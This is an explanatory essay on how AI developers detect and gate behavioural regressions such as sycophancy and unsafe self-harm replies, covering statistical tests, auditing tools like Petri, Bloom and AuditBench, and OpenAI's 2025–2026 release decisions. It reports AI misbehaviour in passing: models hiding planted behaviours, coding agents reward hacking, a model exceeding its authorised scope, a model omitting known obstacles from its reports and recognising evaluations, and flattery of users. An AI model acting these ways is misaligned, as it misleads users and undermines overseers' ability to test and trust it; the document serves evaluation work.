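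The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common compromise. It controls the expected share of discoveries that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The developer ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which

*p* ≤ (*k*/*m*) × *q*

and keeps every result up to that rank. Here *q* is the share of false discoveries the developer is willing to accept. With 5,000 words and *q* at 10%, the result ranked 40th would need a *p*-value of 0.0008 or less to qualify. The standard guarantee assumes independent tests or certain kinds of dependence, and words often occur together, so the true share may differ.

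A simpler check is to repeat the test on fresh prompts. If the developer retests the 288 apparent changes this way, again at the 5% level, about 32 real changes and 12 false ones will remain.

Someone still has to read the replies, because a word count doesn't show whether a word was used appropriately. OpenAI found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate, unlike their uses of "pigeon". A word count can also miss flattery that a chatbot words differently each time.

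### Asking a language model what changed

A language model can read pairs of replies and describe differences in tone or behaviour that don't depend on a particular word. In VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues gave GPT-4o small batches of prompts with two models' replies and asked it to propose ways the models differed, such as one being more formal and the other friendlier. Two other language models then judged, for example, which reply in each pair was friendlier. Each judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and if a judge's answer changed with the order, the system recorded a tie for that judge.

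VibeCheck discards a proposed difference if the judges' kappa is below 0.2 or if the trait doesn't separate the models well enough. It measures separation by scoring each pair 1, 0 or −1, and the average must be at least 0.05. When there are few pairs, a trait can easily reach that threshold by chance. With 100 pairs, for example, a trait would pass if one model scored higher on 20 and the other on 15, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Dunlap and colleagues therefore also check on new pairs whether the surviving traits can identify which model wrote a reply.

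The VibeCheck paper compared the method's findings with those of 200 people who had read replies from ChatGPT and from humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including that ChatGPT was more formal and showed less emotion. But it missed that ChatGPT might make up facts, presumably because detecting this requires checking the facts, whereas formality is apparent from the reply itself.

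Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and tested its claims more strictly in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model described the differences between two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and the system grouped similar descriptions into general claims. A judge then checked each claim on 500 new prompts. The researchers reported how often the behaviour appeared at all and, when it appeared, how often the claim named the right model.

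Keeping these numbers separate is useful because a rare behaviour can still be real. Kempf and colleagues tested a model they had trained on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but using the claim to identify the model gave the right answer all 17 times. Random guessing would achieve that about once in 131,000 attempts.

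They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%, while the older version was more conversational. Whether this was a regression depends on what users needed, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

The system did not detect the assumption in a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. It did report shorter, less detailed replies, which were a real side effect of the training. The assumption could show up in replies to only a few of the WildChat prompts. The system can describe only differences that appear in the replies, so the choice of prompts still matters even when testers aren't looking for a particular fault.

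### Automated auditors

An automated auditor can create situations that might expose a fault instead of waiting for them to arise. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that does this, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short brief for the auditor, a language model that simulates the user. The brief might describe a user who shares a poor business plan, gets defensive and mentions borrowing money. The auditor also simulates any tools the model under test needs, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

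Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 briefs. Anthropic ran each with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model. It also tried to make the conversations more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise a test. Rewriting the briefs and screening the auditor's messages reduced signs of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. That figure includes only cases where the model mentioned being tested. After these changes, some models also missed the subtler opportunities to misbehave.

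The current major version is Petri 3.0. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May that Petri was transferred to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, when this version was released. Meridian Labs has since issued small updates, up to version 3.0.9. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* tests models inside the real Claude Code, Codex and Gemini command-line assistants, with their real system prompts and tools. This reduces the risk of testing a different harness from the one people use, at least for coding assistants.

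Studies with planted faults show how much such tools can miss. VentureBeat reported that an earlier Anthropic agent found seven of ten planted quirks and struggled with subtle ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit it. An investigating agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts.

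Giving the agent summaries of conversations from the first version of Petri lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The effect varied by fault. The agent identified models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and raised the overall success rate to 58.0%.

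These figures probably understate how well auditors would find an ordinary regression, because a chatbot that has become too flattering hasn't usually learned to hide it. Even in AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat. But the researchers had made sure every model had something to find, so the results are little help in estimating how often auditors would raise false alarms.

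An auditor's results can also depend heavily on what it reads beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. In one pairing of auditor and model, giving the auditor an example codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a 1–10 scale. In another, giving it transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when the auditor saw only the abstract of a related paper.

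Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy, but with 20 conversations per condition they could have missed a moderate one. Their three judges agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behaviour). A developer comparing two versions should therefore use the same auditor, brief, judges and any extra material for both. If it upgrades the auditor between releases, it needs to retest the old version with the new auditor.

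### Turning a hunch into a repeatable test

To turn a hunch into a test that other people can run with similar results, the tester first has to define the fault, including what doesn't count. For example, a test for unwanted mentions of goblins should count one in advice about spreadsheets, but not one in a fantasy story the user asked for.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that automates much of the remaining work. While Petri explores what a model might do, Bloom measures how often it does one particular thing. One model analyses the description of the behaviour and any examples, and another step generates scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor then runs the conversations, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

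To validate these scores, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models system prompts that produced ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. The result is encouraging, but a quirk deliberately written into a system prompt is probably more obvious than an accidental side effect of training.

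The researchers also compared the scores from Bloom's judges with people's scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with people, with a rank correlation of 0.86, partly because the researchers had used its mistakes to refine the judging instructions. Scores also depended on the auditor, the model that ran the conversations. With GPT-5 as auditor, the scores of the normal model and one prompted to become increasingly peppy differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points for other auditors.

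A low score may mean the test is too weak to bring out the fault. When Anthropic writes new briefs for Petri, it sometimes tries them on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Developers can likewise try a new test on a version known to have the fault. For instance, a new test for flattery should give the withdrawn GPT-4o update a much higher flattery score than a version that testers consider blunt.

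The conversations that prompted the hunch shouldn't count towards the result, because the tester chose them for showing the fault. The tester should run both versions on the same new scenarios, several times each. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with middling scores varied most between runs, so those need the most repetition. Bloom normally generates different scenarios each time, but for single-turn tests a developer can use exactly the same prompts each time.

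Finally, the developer should keep running the test after fixing the fault. OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality when employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex and found that references to goblins had returned.

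## How test results can decide a release

Even a good test for flattery does not protect users if the company can ignore a bad result. OpenAI admits that before April 2025 it reviewed general behaviour less formally than safety risks, and its managers had to decide on the spot how much the testers' unease should count.

A launch gate is a check that a candidate model must pass before release, and someone must have the authority to block the release. Companies already had such gates for dangerous capabilities. To extend one to ordinary behaviour, a company has to decide what it will not accept, preferably before anyone has seen the results and started hoping for a particular answer.

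### Writing the rule first

The developer starts by naming the behaviours. "Personality" is too broad, because two people can look at the same replies and disagree about whether the personality got worse. "Endorses a factual mistake made by the user" is narrow enough to count. Each behaviour then needs a measure and a margin, which is the largest worsening the company will tolerate. An imaginary company might write these rules:

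| Behaviour | Measure | Limit | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | Share of replies that endorse it | At most 2 points worse than the current version | Block |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | Share of simulated conversations with at least one violation | At most 0.5 points worse, and never above 3% | Block |
| A fault reported by an expert tester | Repeat test on new conversations | No more common than in the current version | Hold for up to a week |
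| Driving users away | Share of users who return within a week | At most 1 point lower | Investigate |

Each limit applies separately, so a large gain in coding can't make up for a failure on self-harm. The return rate in this table is a guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen beyond a set margin, however much the target metrics improve. A drop can be a sign that users are leaving, but a rise doesn't count in the candidate's favour.

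The self-harm rule also has a fixed ceiling, because a candidate can match its predecessor and still be bad.

Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and the user makes a factual mistake in one in ten of them. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow the chatbot to endorse up to 20,000 more of these mistakes every day. That may be acceptable for trivia but probably not for drug doses, so the company might set a tighter margin for medical questions.

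The person who can block a release should not be someone whose success depends on launching it. Someone more senior may need the power to overrule a block, but should have to sign a written explanation. The company should also keep a record of the test results, the objections and the reasons for the decision. This would have helped in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI and the New York Times differ on how explicitly staff had complained about sycophancy before the launch.

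### Why "no significant difference" is a weak pass

Many evaluators pass a new version if it is not significantly worse than the old one. Under this rule, a worse version is more likely to pass if the test is small, because the difference is less likely to reach statistical significance.

Suppose graders find sycophancy in 5% of 2,000 replies from the old version and 6% of 2,000 from the new one. The standard error of the difference is

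√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000)

or about 0.72 percentage points. The difference of 1 point is only 1.4 standard errors, so it isn't statistically significant. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 0.72, or about 2.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with an increase larger than 2 points.

A non-inferiority test turns the burden of proof around. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin *m*, and passes the version only if the data reject that assumption. If *d* is the measured increase in the fault and *SE* its standard error, the new version passes at the 5% level when

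*d* + 1.645 × *SE* < *m*

In the example, 2.2 is greater than 2, so the new version fails. The table compares the two rules for different results, with a 2-point margin.

| Replies per version | Old version | New version | Significantly worse? | Upper bound | Non-inferior? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 200 | 5% | 9% | No | 8.2 points | No |
| 2,000 | 5% | 6% | No | 2.2 points | No |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% | No | 1.1 points | Yes |
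| 20,000 | 5% | 6% | Yes | 1.4 points | Yes |

With 200 replies, the measured rate of sycophancy nearly doubles, yet the new version still passes the usual significance test. With 20,000 replies, the increase is certainly real but within the margin the company has already decided to accept. The company may therefore launch the new version, though it should tell users about the regression.

A company that wants to pass a non-inferiority test has a reason to run a bigger evaluation. If both versions have a true rate of 5%, a test with 2,000 replies per version will pass the new one about 90% of the time. If the new version's true rate is 1 point worse, the same test will pass it only about 40% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 6,400 replies per version.

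When a release must pass many tests, even a sound version may fail one by chance. Suppose there are tests for 20 behaviours, and a version identical to its predecessor has a 90% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance to 90%, the company would need about 4,200 replies per version for each behaviour, assuming the same 5% rate and 2-point margin. The company can afford to have a model grade that many replies, but clinicians would cost much more, which is one reason to keep the list of blocking behaviours short.

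Permitted losses can add up over several updates, as undetected ones can. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference version, and replace that reference only when a new version is clearly better.

### How much a warning should count

Expert testers rarely give a number with a margin of error, but the company still has to decide what to do when they object to a release and the A/B test looks good. Some simple probability helps with that decision.

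Suppose 10% of candidates are bad, meaning they treat users noticeably worse than the current version. Testers flag 70% of the bad candidates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they would flag 70 of the 100 bad ones and 180 of the 900 good ones. Only 70 of the 250 flagged candidates, or 28%, would be bad.

This may look like a reason to launch, since the testers are wrong more often than they are right. But the costs of the two mistakes differ. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a bad candidate and *D* the cost of needlessly delaying a good one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

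0.28 × *L* > 0.72 × *D*

which happens when *L* is more than about 2.6 times *D*. If a needless delay costs a week of slightly better answers and a bad release means a public withdrawal and possible harm to vulnerable people, the condition seems easy to meet.

Now suppose that the flagged candidate also wins its A/B test, and that users like the fault, so 80% of bad candidates win but only 60% of good ones do. Of the flagged candidates, 56 bad ones and 108 good ones would win, so the probability that a flagged winner is bad is 56/164, or about 34%. This is slightly higher than before the A/B test, whereas a win would have lowered the probability if users disliked the fault. Blocking the release is now the better choice if a bad release does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a needless delay.

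The calculation assumes that the testers' flags and the A/B results are independent once we know whether a candidate is good or bad. They might not be, because testers may mistakenly flag good candidates for being warm, and users may like warmth. If flagged good candidates also won 80% of the time, the company would learn nothing from a win, and the probability would stay at 28%.

All of these inputs are invented. To replace them with real ones, a company needs a record of its testers' past warnings and some idea of whether users enjoy the suspected fault.

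Running a new test for the suspected fault is better than launching at once or blocking the release indefinitely. Suppose the test detects 90% of bad candidates, wrongly fails 10% of good ones and makes errors that are independent of the earlier evidence. If a candidate that won its A/B test but was flagged by testers fails this new test, the probability that it is bad rises from 34% to 82%. If it passes, the probability falls to about 5%. A few days of testing would settle most such disputes, provided that the testers had described the fault clearly enough for someone to build the test.

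### What OpenAI promised and what it published

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A ...". It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

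The promised tests are the easiest part to check. OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Aigazine reports that the model's mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. If OpenAI built that test from cases its older models had failed, as it has done with other difficult test sets, part of the gain comes from how it chose the cases.

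OpenAI then made these tests a regular part of its reports. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) describes test categories added in November for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The August 2026 card and OpenAI's 7 October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still include simulated conversations about mental health.

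The August 2026 card has sections on emotional reliance and factual errors but none on sycophancy, so readers can't tell from it whether GPT-5.6 Sol flatters people more or less than the model it replaced. OpenAI may well have tested for sycophancy without publishing the results.

There is also little public evidence of how the results affect decisions. The August card gives no pass mark for its behavioural tests. On its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it publishes results between launches, OpenAI describes them as "one part of our decision-making", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. That is sensible, since no single score should decide everything, but it leaves open whether any score can stop a launch.

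OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's process more broadly. It covers sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. None of its headings is about how a chatbot responds to an ordinary user who wants praise for a bad idea.

OpenAI has done better at admitting known regressions. Its recent system cards report several, including some that a company worried only about publicity would have left out, and this partly keeps the promise to explain limitations. But OpenAI can report a regression and still release the model, and three decisions in 2026 give some idea of which regressions it considers serious enough to block a release.

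### GPT-5.6 Sol and the conflicting self-harm results

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users. The company compared it with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in long conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of replies that followed policy:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
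|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression. But its online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of these subjects, so it launched the model. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

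Two things could reasonably explain the difference. The simulated users are much harder to handle than typical ones. OpenAI also runs its tests of forbidden content on the model alone. If it did the same here, the test left out safeguards in the live product that may have prevented some of the bad replies.

The online experiment may also have been too small. Suppose each arm had 100,000 users and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in October 2025. That is 150 people per arm. If the share of them who received a bad reply doubled from 2% to 4%, the count would rise from three to six, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. OpenAI does not give the size of its experiment in the card, so its failure to observe an increase is hard to interpret.

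The decision was still defensible. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and its self-harm score was better than that of the version ChatGPT had used in May. OpenAI also had better live evidence than in April 2025, because it looked for bad replies instead of counting thumbs-up clicks. But a company with a preset margin of, say, 2 points for self-harm would have had to block the release or explain in writing why it was waiving the rule.

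The emotional reliance result shows the weakness of the significance rule even more clearly. The share of replies that broke policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, yet OpenAI called the models "largely comparable" on everything except self-harm, presumably because the difference wasn't statistically significant. If replies were independent, a difference that large would be significant with about 240 replies per version. Replies within one conversation are not independent, so OpenAI may have tested many more than that without reaching significance. But if the 2.8-point increase wasn't significant, the data also couldn't rule out an increase of about 5 points.

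OpenAI found significant regressions on gore and sexual content too. For sexual content, it added a filter outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users. This can be a good way to pass a release check without retraining, if the company tests the model and the filter together. Sycophancy is harder to filter because an unjustified compliment looks much like a deserved one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

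In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

If the reporting is right, OpenAI can call off a planned launch because of how a model behaves. But a model that exceeds its authority while using tools might break into someone else's computer, so OpenAI had much stronger reasons to stop it than to stop a model that flatters users. The case therefore provides little evidence of how the company would treat the next sycophantic update.

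OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a behavioural regression because users need to know about such obstacles. For example, someone who asks for a report on sales in all regions needs to know if the data for one region were missing.

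The card also describes a release gate working as intended. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, so before release it adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests. Thezvi credits the company for reporting this plainly but notes that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

Thezvi also doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score can stay the same while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. This is a serious problem for any launch gate, and testing more conversations doesn't help, because they could all have the same bias.

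### GPT-6 Luna and the price of shorter answers

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's annex to the system card shows that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

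Scores on OpenAI's health tests also fell. The MentalHealthBench score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the decline is about 2.2 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. The HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and the score on its harder variant fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

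Shorter replies do not fully explain the drop in HealthBench scores, because OpenAI had already adjusted the scores for length. Average reply length fell by about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. If OpenAI used the same adjustment as in August, the unadjusted score fell by about 4.5 points, and the adjustment removed about half of that drop, leaving 2.2 points.

The choice of reference matters here too:

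| Version | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench, unadjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 1,567 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | 3,361 | 50.4 | about 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | 2,970 | 48.2 | about 54.0 |

Free users' health answers got worse twice in under three months on the adjusted scores, by 5.1 points in total, but on the unadjusted scores they got much better and then lost part of the gain. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards may not be directly comparable, and the unadjusted October figures are estimates from the August formula, so neither trend is strong evidence. A company could still pick whichever comparison suited it unless it had chosen the reference version and the adjustment beforehand.

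The update may have been justified despite its lower accuracy and health scores, because flattery can do harm and people may find the relevant warning more easily in a shorter answer. But Infobae reports that Mixed, a site that covers AI, complained that OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations and no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Outsiders can therefore see how much the accuracy and health scores fell, but not how much flattery the update removed.

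A release gate would have forced OpenAI to state the tradeoff between less flattery and a lower HealthBench score. With a 2-point margin on HealthBench, the update would have failed, since the point estimate of the loss alone was 2.2 points. OpenAI could then have fixed the errors before release, or decided that the drop in flattery was large enough to justify an exception and published the size of both changes.

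### Releasing an update in stages

Some faults will pass any release test, so it also matters how many people encounter them and for how long. A company can limit both by releasing an update gradually and being ready to withdraw it.

| Step | What it can reveal | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in preview | Obvious changes in tone and faults in the volunteers' own work | People who chose to try a new version |
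| Gradual rollout | Faults common enough to appear in a small share of traffic | A small group at first, usually without knowing it |
| Soak period | Faults that take days to develop | The same group, for longer |
| Monitoring after launch | Rare faults and unexpected uses | Everyone |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it limits how long a fault lasts | Everyone who used the version before its withdrawal |

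Opt-in testing is arguably the fairest kind, because the volunteers have agreed to the risk. But volunteers are not typical users, and people in a crisis are especially unlikely to sign up. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models, which began in June 2026, alongside several weeks of searching for weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Such a preview can improve security a great deal, but it does very little to detect flattery unless someone asks the users about it.

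In a gradual rollout, the company gives the update to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A soak period is the minimum time an update must stay at one stage. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users and holds an update at 1% for three days, then at 10% for four. If staff discover a serious fault at the end of the fifth day, users will have been exposed to it for 23 million user-days, compared with 500 million if the company had released the update to everyone immediately.

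A gradual rollout also produces fewer warnings, because fewer users have the new version. A fault that appears once per million user-days would show up about three times in the three days at 1%, but about 100 times on the first day of a full release. Staff could easily dismiss three odd complaints. A gradual rollout therefore works best for faults that are common or easy to recognise. To find rare ones, the company needs to search the early conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

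OpenAI released its April 2025 update in stages but left hardly any time to watch for problems at each one, and everyone had the update before the company concluded that something was wrong. If OpenAI had held it at 10% of users over the weekend, the other 90% would have kept the old version. Tens of millions of people would still have used the update, which was probably enough for such blatant flattery to be widely noticed and mocked in public.

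Companies also stage releases for reasons unrelated to behaviour. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, it phased them into ChatGPT to keep the service stable, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) reports that paying subscribers got GPT-6.2 first, in November, and that OpenAI had not yet announced a date for free users. Because paying subscribers differ from free users, comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the new model. To measure that effect, the company has to choose the early users at random.

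Teams need a separate rule for monitoring. If staff test for a rise in some fault every day at the 5% level, using a fresh sample each time, they have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks even when nothing has changed. Teams that get too many false alarms learn to ignore alarms. The Bonferroni correction would keep the risk over the two weeks to about 5%, but it would also slow the detection of real faults. For a severe fault, it may be better to accept the false alarms and have someone read the conversations.

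A company can roll back a release only if it has kept the old version ready to run. Even after a rollback, flattering replies stay in people's conversations, where the restored model may continue in the same manner, and some people may already have acted on bad advice. The company should rehearse rollbacks, decide in advance what will trigger one, and check that the version it plans to restore is good.

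### Objections to blocking releases

A gate can delay a release, and the delay can hurt the people the gate is meant to protect. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 followed its safety rules for teenagers 91% to 94% of the time, against 77% to 80% for GPT-6, according to *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех*. If a tester had held that release for a month over its slightly smug tone, teenagers would have spent the month with a model that broke the rules more often. A developer should compare the candidate with the version people will keep using in the meantime, which may have worse faults.

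Holding a release to fix a fault in the chatbot's tone can delay a safety improvement bundled with it. This is a good reason to keep holds short and release urgent fixes separately, but it is a weak argument against gates in general, because companies choose to bundle their changes and can often ship the safety improvement alone.

A few testers might also use a veto to impose their taste. This risk is greater now that the Model Spec contains so little detailed guidance on style. A reasonable compromise is to let any experienced tester hold a release for a few days, but to require a reproducible fault for anything longer. Over time, the company would learn whose holds tended to uncover faults.

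Using a test score to decide releases can also make the test less reliable, because the team will be tempted to train for the score instead of the behaviour. Even without such training, repeated attempts can get a bad version through. A version that is worse than the current one by exactly the non-inferiority margin has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the team submits ten equally bad versions to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

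The company can reduce this problem by keeping some test conversations away from the people who train the model, using a different grader for the final decision, and counting failed attempts. It should also replace the hidden conversations from time to time, since each result reveals a little about them. These measures don't work well if the model can tell when it is being tested. In that case, conversations drawn from ordinary use are probably the best defence.

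Commercial pressure is harder to eliminate by design. When GPT-5 replaced the more effusive GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it felt colder, and within weeks Sam Altman said OpenAI had already made it warmer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, and OpenAI was right to listen. But paying customers mostly push toward more agreeable chatbots, and a release test that blocks flattery will sometimes stop a version they would have preferred.

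Arizona's attorney general makes a much stronger accusation. In a complaint filed on 14 October 2026, she alleges that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT exceptionally sycophantic in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. No court has ruled on this. Whatever the outcome, a company that expects lawsuits over a bad release to cost it money has more reason to accept a delay.

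OpenAI still sets the margins, runs the tests, grades the replies and decides whether to launch, so honest mistakes can go unnoticed. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It deserves credit for saying so, but the correction came after the launch. An easy precaution is to include an older model with a known score in every test run, because a change in that score would show that something is wrong with the setup.

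Outside researchers also test these models. Digital Trends mentions a study in which researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Such studies usually come after release, when they can show that a company made a good or bad decision but can't change it. An outside group could have more influence if it received each candidate before release and tested it on conversations the company had never seen.

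Even without early access, outsiders could check much more if companies published their margins before testing and their raw counts afterwards. OpenAI showed the factual error rates for the October update to GPT-6 Luna only in a chart. With the number of replies and errors for each version, anyone could calculate the upper bound and see how large an increase OpenAI had been prepared to accept.
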